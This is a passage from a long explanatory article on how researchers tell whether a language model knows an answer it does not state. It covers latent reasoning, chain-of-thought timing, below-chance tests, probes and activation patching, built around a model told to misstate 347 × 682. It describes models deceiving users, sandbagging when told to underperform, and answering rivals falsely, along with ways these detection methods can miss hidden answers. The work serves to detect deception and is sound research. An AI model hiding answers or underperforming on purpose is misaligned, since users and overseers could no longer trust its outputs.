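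Questions about famous people are also a problem because the names of the song and the mother may have appeared together in the training text, so the model could link them without identifying the singer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions where this might have happened.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) instead trained four models, including GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included a question combining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer such questions. The researchers then tested the models on combined questions about the other 243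 pairs. The models could recall the separate facts and usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

The direct answers did not improve when Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. That order might have helped because a model can't use Hay to look up a birthplace if it identifies Hay only after passing the layer that stores the birthplace.

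Models did better when one fact was invented and the other was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 63 types of question, the model answered about 20% correctly without writing anything first, well above chance. It could recall about 65% of the real facts when asked for them separately, so it still failed on most of the questions for which it had both facts. Models could also combine two invented facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact helped so much.

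Newer models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. It did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

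A model can therefore know each fact without having the combined answer available. A researcher who checked only that a model knew who Russ's wife was and where she was born could easily mistake an error about the city for a lie.

### Meaningless tokens before the answer

Adding irrelevant text to a prompt can help a model answer a question. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems and made it answer immediately. It got 45.2% right, and 51.0% when each problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text, and stating the problem five times worked about as well.

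The extra positions probably help because they let the model do more computation in parallel. They do not add depth, because no result returns to the bottom layer. They therefore can't replace written steps when a problem requires many steps in sequence. Nobody has yet shown what the model computes at these positions.

A reader objected that the filler might simply signal that accuracy was important. The original prompt did tell the model that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt replied by varying the wording:

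| Prompt given to Claude Opus 4.5 | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No filler, and no mention of any | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Extra space promised, but no filler given | 45.8% |

The wording made almost no difference, at least for this model. The filler itself may still act as a signal, but then counting, dots and Latin text would all have to act as the same signal.

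Not every model benefits. GPT-4's score on the same problems barely changed, from 16.6% to 16.9%. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68.3%.

### The same model with reasoning off and on

When Greenblatt let Opus 4.5 use 12,000 tokens of reasoning on the 907 competition problems, its score rose to 90.6%. Filler had closed only about an eighth of that gap. Deng and colleagues report similar gaps for older models on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

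| Model | Problems | Direct | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 3% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 44% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Competition mathematics | 45.2% | 90.6% |

From the last row, Opus 4.5 must have got at least 45% of the competition problems, or about 410, wrong when answering directly and right after reasoning. With meaningless numbers added to the prompt as filler, that minimum falls to about 360. The model, the problems and the reasoning budget are the same in both cases, so the filler removed around 50 problems from the disputed group.

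Memorized answers can also hide the gap. Greenblatt first tried well-known competition problems, and Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of them directly, regardless of difficulty, probably because it had seen the answers in training. Such problems are not reasoning-only for this model, but changing the numbers might make them so.

Direct answers are improving, though more slowly than answers with reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time. Without written reasoning, this length has doubled about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks with reasoning, where it doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. If that continues, there will still be questions that models can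 answer only with written reasoning. Models will learn to answer some of the current ones directly, but they will also begin to use reasoning to answer harder questions that they couldn't answer before.

A list of reasoning-only questions is therefore valid only for a particular model, prompt and date. On the 907 competition problems, direct scores ranged from about 10% for Claude Haiku 3 to 47% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a list made for one would be badly wrong for the other. A researcher who finds that a model can't multiply 347 by 682 directly has to check again after the developer retrains the model, or even after the researcher adds a few lines to the prompt.

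## At what point in its written reasoning does a model have the answer?

When the model in the running example reasons in writing, it starts without the product of 347 and 682 and has it by the end. The digits 236,654 appear only in the last line, but the model may have the answer slightly earlier, before the text shows it. Several research groups have tried to find the point at which a model first has the answer.

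### Three ways to date an answer

The oldest method is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer from what it has written so far. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. The researchers collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, most three to six sentences long. They cut each piece off after each sentence in turn, asked for the most likely answer, and counted how often it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning.

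On three tests of school science, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and answers given partway through the reasoning rarely matched the final one until the last two sentences. Lanham and colleagues also used addition problems where the model had to supply a number. Answers given without reasoning matched those given with it more often when the sums were easier and when the model was larger.

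The second method applies a probe to the model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce at each position in the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations, in this case the model's final answer. Researchers train it on replies whose final answers they already know, then apply it at successive points in new replies without interrupting the model.

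The third method uses only the text. A reader, usually another language model, reads the reasoning up to some point and judges whether it reveals the answer. The reader must be allowed to reply that it can't tell yet, because otherwise it may work out the answer itself.

These methods can place the answer at different points in the same reply. A forced answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, a probe shows what information is present in the activations, and a reader shows when a user could know the answer from the text. Forcing an answer also interrupts the model's reasoning, so the model may give an answer that it would later have rejected.

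### Easy and hard questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two open models trained to reason at length before answering. They compared results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, with results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the questions had four options.

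On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning. The reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could identify it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy changed during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model arrives at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

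Two of DeepSeek-R1's replies illustrate the difference. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the start. When asked about a line of Python 3 code, the model first favoured the answer that would be right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At the 38th step, the model compared the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed.

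Models backtracked or reconsidered about half as often, per step, in replies where the probe was confident throughout, which suggests that these passages often reflect real uncertainty. But the passages did not reliably occur near changes in the probe's prediction, so a "wait" in the text is poor evidence of exactly when a model changed its answer.

How early the probe can predict the answer also depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, it could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answers early, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

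### Before the first word of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes on activations at the last token before the reasoning begins. They tested five small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For each test, they found a direction by taking the difference between the average activations for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and the average for those it answered "no". The probe scores a new question by how closely its activations align with this direction.

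They report the probes' success as AUC, the area under a curve that plots a classifier's hits against its false alarms as the threshold for a "yes" falls. AUC equals the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model will answer "yes" than to a randomly chosen one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures below are averages over the five models.

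| Test | AUC before reasoning | Right directly | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | over 0.99 | 78% | 80% |
| Judging social behaviour | over 0.99 | 86% | 86% |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 0.91 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.75 | 69% | 78% |

Cox and colleagues point out that the probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, and suggest that the models compute those answers while they write. The sports questions fit this explanation less well, because reasoning improved accuracy there by almost as much, yet the final answers were still highly predictable before the reasoning began.

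A probe can also detect something that accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test for this, Cox and colleagues steered the model towards the opposite answer by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token it wrote. This flipped more than half of the answers. Equally large additions in unrelated directions flipped fewer. They still flipped a fair number, because a sufficiently disrupted model guesses between the two options and is wrong half the time. In some of the flipped replies, the model invented a false premise to support the new answer, while in others it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow.

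The direction therefore affects the answer. But the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer was fixed before the model began to write. Cox and colleagues think the direction may represent a general concept, such as "implausible", rather than the answer itself. Steering also had little success on the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length.

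Another experiment, in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removed the direction for the answer instead of adding to it. On one test, this changed whether a 32-billion-parameter model was right in up to 55% of cases.

### How far ahead models plan

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models plan only a step or two ahead. Their probe passes the activations at a single token through a small trained network and then through the model's own output layer, which turns them into token probabilities. They trained versions of it to predict the final answer, each of the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained specifically for the tasks.

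Their 12 datasets fall into three groups:

- Three tasks require an explicit procedure. Parity asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, Cycle asks whether two points in a network are connected, and Subsum asks for the last digit of the largest sum that part of a list can give.
- Five contain mathematics or logic problems in ordinary language, including GSM8K and competition problems, with the mathematics rewritten as multiple choice.
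- Four test knowledge or understanding of a text, including MMLU, GPQA and a set of commonsense questions.

On Parity, the probability of the final answer stayed at about 0.5 until the model counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. A running count should produce this pattern, because each further occurrence of the digit switches the count between even and odd. On Cycle, the answer became readable only after the model had traced a complete path or loop.

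On MMLU and the commonsense questions, the probe could often predict the answer early. But these early predictions were correct less often than the model's direct answers, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression rather than the result of a hidden calculation. The other two measures also showed little sign of a long-range plan. The probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but were generally less accurate for tokens further ahead. The probe predicted the length of the reasoning well only on Parity and Subsum, where the length grows with the length of the question.

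Differences in task explain most of the conflict between these studies. Boppana et al. and Xu et al. both found early signals on recall questions. The strongest evidence for late answers comes from tasks that require a procedure. On two of these, Parity and Cycle, the models' direct answers were no better than chance, so there was probably no early answer for a probe to find.

The type of probe may explain some of the rest. Xu and colleagues probed one token at a time, which can miss information spread over several tokens. Boppana and colleagues combined information from all the tokens so far, after simple probes on single tokens had performed near chance.

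Results for recall questions also vary between models. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) used a probe to look for the final answer to MMLU questions in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at the end of the prompt. The probe was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So researchers can't assume, even for easy questions, that a model has its answer before it starts to reason.

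### A predictable answer may not be a computed one

Predicting which answer a model will give does not show that the model has worked out the right one. Suppose a user asks whether 347 × 682 is more than 236,000. A model that relies on the rounded estimate of 238,000 will correctly answer "yes", and a probe may detect that it is leaning towards "yes" before it writes anything. But the model has not calculated the product. If the user had asked about 237,000, the same estimate would have led it to answer "yes" incorrectly.

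When a question has only two possible answers, a probe may need only the model's first leaning to predict its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave a small Qwen model yes-or-no arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. At each token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two possible verdicts. In the main tests, the model's preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. In a test of choosing the larger of two sums, the model also settled early on eight wrong verdicts.

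Han and colleagues found the same on four-option questions. On 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, their probe picked the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking what the model would say.

Sometimes a probe tracks only what the model is about to write. Han and colleagues used puzzles in which a model often mentions wrong candidates before it reaches the right one. One token before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to identify the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU, however, the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the next option mentioned. The two experiments differed in too many ways for Han and colleagues to explain the reversal. Still,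 a probe placed just before a model writes 236,654 could well find those digits whether the model worked them out long before or only just then.

### What a probe on a number would have to show

An open numerical answer is a better test, because a vague leaning can't produce the right number. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) used short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Every value was a single digit, so a probe had to choose among ten possibilities. The researchers trained and tested the probes on different sums, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing that 2 + 3 is 5.

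For values that took at least two steps to find, the best probes were right only about 17% to 26% of the time before the reasoning began, and 93% to 100% of the time during it. The pattern held for all nine models. In the problem above, the probes could read B before A, the order in which the model worked them out. Kudo and colleagues also replaced some of a model's activations with ones from a different problem. Doing this in the reasoning could change the final answer, but doing it in the question could not.

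A probe for 347 × 682 would need to pass a harder test. It should identify all six digits, or at least the hundreds digit, which an estimate doesn't give. It should succeed on products outside its training data, and well before the model begins to write the result. It must also be too simple to multiply the two factors itself.

Replies in which the model writes a wrong product would be the most informative. If the probe finds the correct product, 236,654, and the model then writes 236,254, the correct value was present, although this alone doesn't show that the model believed it. If the probe finds 236,254, it has only predicted the model's output.

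### How an answer arrives during a reply

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, come closest to finding when a model reaches the answer to questions it gets right only by reasoning. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems, cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and forcing an answer. This method works for open numerical answers as well as multiple choice. They kept only replies in which the model's answer without reasoning was wrong and the reasoning made the correct answer much more probable.

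The models usually reached the answer suddenly. When gpt-oss-20b solved problems from MATH-500, one sentence typically raised its confidence 4.6 times as much as any other. This sentence often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in a Gemma 4 model, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The models often kept checking after that, but their answers hardly changed.

Scalena and colleagues confirmed this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. The model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence, and in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after it.

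On such questions, a model can lack the answer at the start of a reply and have it halfway through. For the model in the running example, forced answers might look like this:

| What the model has written | Forced answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 236,254 |
| 208,200 and 27,760 | A number close to the product |
| 208,200, 27,760 and 694 | 236,654, if it can add the three numbers directly |
| The three numbers and their sum | 236,654 |

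A model can therefore write the same false sentence in one reply both before and after it has the answer. Suppose it begins, "The product is 236,254", then works through the steps and writes 236,654. It ends by repeating, "The product is 236,254", because the prompt told it to deceive the user. Only the repetition contradicts an answer the model had already reached, so a single knowledge label for the whole reply would be wrong about one of the two statements.

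The model could also contradict an answer that it never wrote down. If it can add the three numbers directly, it already has the product once it has written 694. It could stop there and report the wrong total, 236,254, and a reader who looked only for the correct total in the text would conclude that the model had never found it.

A contradiction may still be an honest mistake. Scalena and colleagues found that models often held one answer with some confidence before moving to another. When a small Llama model gave wrong answers, Kudo and colleagues had often found the correct value at an earlier step with their probe. A model might likewise reach 236,654, make a mistake while checking it, and sincerely report 236,254. Before calling the final statement a lie, a researcher needs evidence that the model still had the right answer when it made the statement. One test is to cut the reply just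 before the final statement, remove any instruction to deceive, and ask for the product again.

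## How can a hidden right answer be told from one that was never computed?

When a model immediately replies with the wrong product, 236,254, it may have computed the correct one, 236,654, and written something else, or it may never have computed it. The reply is the same in both cases. Researchers can cut a written solution short and ask for the product again, but a direct answer has no working to cut. They can instead look for a difference in the model's answers to many similar questions, or in its activations while it answers one of them.

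### Scoring below chance

Psychologists have a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which an examiner shows someone 50 line drawings, then presents each one beside a new drawing and asks which they saw before. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) explains that people who fake a loss often score below chance because they avoid the right answers, which requires recognising them.

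Suppose a researcher gives a model 100 products under a pressured prompt, each with one right and one wrong option in random order, and the model picks the right one 35 times. A guesser would average 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ½ × ½) = 5, so 35 is three standard deviations too low. The exact probability that a guesser gets 35 or fewer is:

P(X ≤ 35) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 35)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0018

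That is about 1 in 570. A score this low is good evidence if the researcher ran one test, but much weaker evidence if it was the lowest from several hundred combinations of models and prompts.

The score also doesn't show which wrong answers were deliberate. The simplest explanation is that the model recognised and avoided the right answer 30 times and guessed the other 70, getting half of those right. It would then have given 65 wrong answers, of which only 30 were deliberate.

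A model can also avoid the right answer without computing all of it. The product of 347 and 682 must end in 4, because 7 × 2 = 14. If the options are 236,654 and 236,651, a model that has worked out only the last digit can avoid the right one, and it could score zero on 100 such questions without completing any of the multiplications. The wrong option 235,754 would be better because it has the right last digit, is close to the right size and passes casting out nines. Other partial checks could still distinguish it from the right answer, so a score below chance shows that the model had some information about the right answers, but rarely that it had computed them.

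Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the method on three small models, using four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%, and the models had to reply with a single letter. When told to underperform, they did not score below chance in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by choosing E or F on 58% of questions, regardless of which option was correct. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

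Two of the models had the information needed to score below chance but didn't use it when told to do badly. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option instead, their scores fell as low as 2.4% and 3.0%.

Llama's habit of choosing E or F could also be mistaken for hiding the right answers. If few of the right answers had been at those letters, the model would have scored below chance even if it knew none of them. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up, therefore shuffles the options and checks whether a model keeps choosing the same letters or the same content.

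A score at chance does not prove ignorance either. Orthey and colleagues note that many people who fake a loss deliberately answer at random, so the test does not detect them.

### How open answers go wrong

When a model has to write a six-digit number itself, a guess is almost never right, so its accuracy can't fall noticeably below chance. The researcher can instead compare the model's mistakes under neutral and pressured prompts.

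If a model usually gets one or two middle digits wrong under a neutral prompt and makes the same kind of mistake under pressure, its errors are not evidence of a hidden answer. Writing 236,657 under pressure would be more suspicious if the model almost always got the last digit right under neutral prompts, because it may have computed the correct last digit, 4, and changed it. But that would be evidence only about the last digit, not about the hundreds digit, which is the hard one to compute.

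The most informative pattern is a constant error. Suppose the model gives these answers under pressure:

| Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 347 × 682 | 236,654 | 236,254 |
| 519 × 274 | 142,206 | 141,806 |
| 863 × 457 | 394,391 | 393,991 |

Every false answer is 400 too low. Adding 400 gives the right product each time, so the false answers contain as much information as the true ones. To produce them, the model must have done enough arithmetic to determine the whole product, not just a rough estimate or the last digit.

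A faulty method could have the same effect. If the model always lost 4 from the carry into the hundreds, as in the slip described earlier for 236,254, all its answers would be 400 too low and it would never have computed the right product. But this fault should also appear under neutral prompts. If the answers are 400 too low only under pressure, the pressure is changing them. Even then, the model might make the change at an intermediate step and never compute 236,654.

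The researcher should find the rule on some questions and test it on others, because if they try enough rules, one will fit any three mistakes. If a model replaces the right answer with an arbitrary number, there will be no rule to find.

### Latent knowledge and "quirky" models

Researchers often use the term *latent knowledge* for information that a model has but does not express. The term comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to get the truth from an AI system whose answers people cannot trust or easily check.

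Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models with known latent knowledge to test probes on. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which gave 96 "quirky" models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In most of the arithmetic sets, including one on multiplying numbers up to 999, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high. Such a model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob when shown "347 × 682 = 236,654", and the reverse when the result shown is 336,654.

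Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. They measured success as the share of a gap in AUC that a probe closed:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is roughly the AUC of a probe that follows Bob's errors, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, which is about three quarters of the gap. On multiplication, it recovered 88% of the gap in this harder test.

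The probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed Bob's answers instead of the truth.

These results show that a model can represent the truth while giving a false answer, but they don't show that it computed a product. The prompt already contained a number, and the model only had to judge it. A rounded estimate is enough to tell 236,654 from 336,654. The other wrong results in the set differed from one of these two numbers in a single digit, which a partial check can often catch.

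Mallen and colleagues also point out that for Alice, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on her prompts could be tracking either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it answered every rival falsely, then applied a probe trained only on conversations with allies. At the final layer, the probe's AUC for the truth in rival conversations was 0.006, which means its scores followed the model's false answers almost perfectly.

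The first probe had learned to track what the model was supposed to say. In rival conversations the required answer is always the opposite of the true one, so the probe's AUC of 0.006 for the truth is an AUC of 0.994 for the required answer. The model had not erased the truth, since a second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, recovered it with an AUC of 1.000.

So later work supports Mallen and colleagues' main finding, at least when researchers have labelled examples of false answers to train on. In Jayabahu's main experiment, however, the probe may have been reading a copy of a value stated in the prompt. In another version, the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe was then at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, as expected if the model had to compute the value first. This is closer to the case of a hidden product,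 although it takes only one comparison. Also, in a repeat run, the model answered just 55% of rivals falsely.

In another success, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it, then recovered the word from the model's internal activity (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*).

### Facts that models recognise but do not produce

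A model can also fail to express something it knows without being trained or told to answer falsely. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. They collected 1,000 answers to each question, paired correct answers with incorrect ones, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer ranked higher. They ranked the answers externally, by probabilities the model outputs, and internally, with a probe on its activations. If the internal ranking is better, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

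One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which made 8 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of writing them put the correct one higher in 3 of the 8 pairs, while the probe did so in all 8.

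On average across the three models, the internal measure was 40% higher than the best external one, but the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that later research also found that frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by storing them. The paper tests recall without a probe by giving a model the first token of the right answer and checking whether it can supply the rest. As a control, it also gives the model the first tokens of equally likely wrong answers.

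A model that says "BMW" in these conditions may have the right information without hiding anything. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined cases where a probe and a model's output disagreed, using two older models and three sets of questions. In most of these cases, either the probe or the model was unsure. Only one set had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that set.

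These methods are also less informative about multiplication. A model that recognises "Volvo Buses" must have learned something about the bus, because the name can't be worked out from the question. But a model that prefers 236,654 to 236,254 could have checked the two numbers after seeing them. Giving it the first token, "236", would supply the easier half of the answer.

### Why a probe can mislead

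A probe may compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The activations for 347 × 682 contain both factors, so a large probe could learn to multiply them.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a test called a control task. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, then trained the same kinds of probe on labels assigned to words at random. A probe can predict the random labels only by memorizing them. The difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity, indicates how much of the probe's success reflects the model.

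| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorizing, so its success is weaker evidence about the model. Control tasks remain a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains probing results in terms of selectivity.

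Random labels test whether a probe can memorize, so they would not reveal a probe that has learned the rule for multiplication. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tried a different check in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave a small Gemma model sums of two three-digit numbers under an ordinary prompt and selected 800 examples, half of which the model had got wrong. In the deeper layers, one set of probes could read the first digit the model was about to write, and another could read the first digit of the correct sum, each with over 90% accuracy. Since half of the model's answers were wrong, the second set must have found the right digit in at least 80% of the cases the model got wrong.

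To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where probes could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy but could not read the first digit of the sum. If the probes were adding, they should have found that digit once both numbers were available. The argument is good but not conclusive, since later layers might hold the numbers in a form that is easier to add. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the sum. Nobody had asked this model to answer falsely, so its errors were ordinary mistakes, yet a probe could find the right digit. Finding the right answer with a probe is therefore not enough to show that a model was hiding it.

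A probe may also track a property that only correlates with truth. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, the philosophers B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the probes did worse than chance. They may have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation" or "commonly believed", which matches truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. Similarly, a probe trained on multiplication could learn to recognise results of about the right size instead of correct ones.

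Other probes predict whether a model will answer correctly, but they may detect only how hard a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did, but on mathematics they gave no advantage. So a probe that predicts a model's multiplication errors may well not be detecting anything specific to that model.

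### What an intervention adds

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Jayabahu tried to make the deceptive Gemma model truthful by adding the successful probe's direction to its activations. At most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

Researchers can test whether information affects an answer by replacing activations with ones from another run, as Kudo and colleagues did. This is called activation patching. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) uses it to study models that give in to a user's mistaken opinion. The researchers gave the model a question containing the opinion, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the same question without the opinion, and measured how the probabilities of the answers changed. They also did the reverse. If inserting the activations from the question without the opinion restores the right answer, the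 opinion must have affected the model's activations by that layer.

In the running example, suppose the model's answers are 400 too low only under pressure, and a probe finds the right product, 236,654, in its activations. The researcher could replace that part of the activations with the corresponding part from a run on 347 × 683, which equals 237,001. If the model then answers 236,601, which is 400 below the new product, it was using the right product to produce the false answer.

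However, an intervention can also supply an answer that the model did not have. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run where it had to answer directly. They sorted the activations by whether inserting them produced the right answer. They then used the two groups to build a direction for each question, and turned the activations at the end of the direct prompt towards it. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 46% to 85% over 25 sets of questions, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing.

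This does not show that the model knew the answers when it replied directly. The activations came from reasoning it had already written, and Mehrafarin and Konstas needed the answer key to sort them. On questions that required calculation, the model also wrote a few short steps before answering. In one arithmetic problem, its direct answer was −40, but after the intervention it wrote four lines and reached the correct answer, 48. The intervention helped the model find the answer rather than revealing one it had already computed. To show that the model had already computed a product, a researcher would have to insert activations from runs with no written reasoning and choose them without using the right answer.

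### Judging one false answer

Suppose a model has replied 236,254 under a pressured prompt. The main kinds of evidence would support different conclusions about that reply:

| Evidence | What it shows about the reply |
|---|---|
| The model makes similar mistakes under neutral prompts | It is probably an ordinary error |
| The model scores 35 out of 100 on two-option products | The model had information about some right answers, perhaps not this one |
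| Its answers are 400 too low, but only under pressure | It computed enough to determine the product |
| A well-controlled probe finds all six digits of 236,654 | The product was present, but the model may not have used it |
| Changing the product inside the model changes the reply to match | The model used the right product to produce the false one |

The model may have computed the product even if none of the tests finds any sign of it. It could have deliberately answered at random. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model may be using information that a probe fails to find. The product might be spread over several tokens or stored in a form that a simple probe can't read.

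A null result is more convincing if the same tests detect an answer known to be there. The researcher could state the product in the prompt, tell the model to give a different number, and check that the probe finds 236,654. This is an easier case than a computed product, because Jayabahu's probes could read a stated value by layer 4 but an inferred one only much deeper. Products that the model reliably gets right when answering directly are a better check, since it has to compute or recall those itself. Suppose the probe finds such products even when the model is told to misstate them, but finds nothing for 347 × 682, and the model gets only 4 out of 100 attempts right under a neutral prompt. In that case, the model most likely never computed 236,654.

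## What must a speaker believe for a false answer to be a lie?

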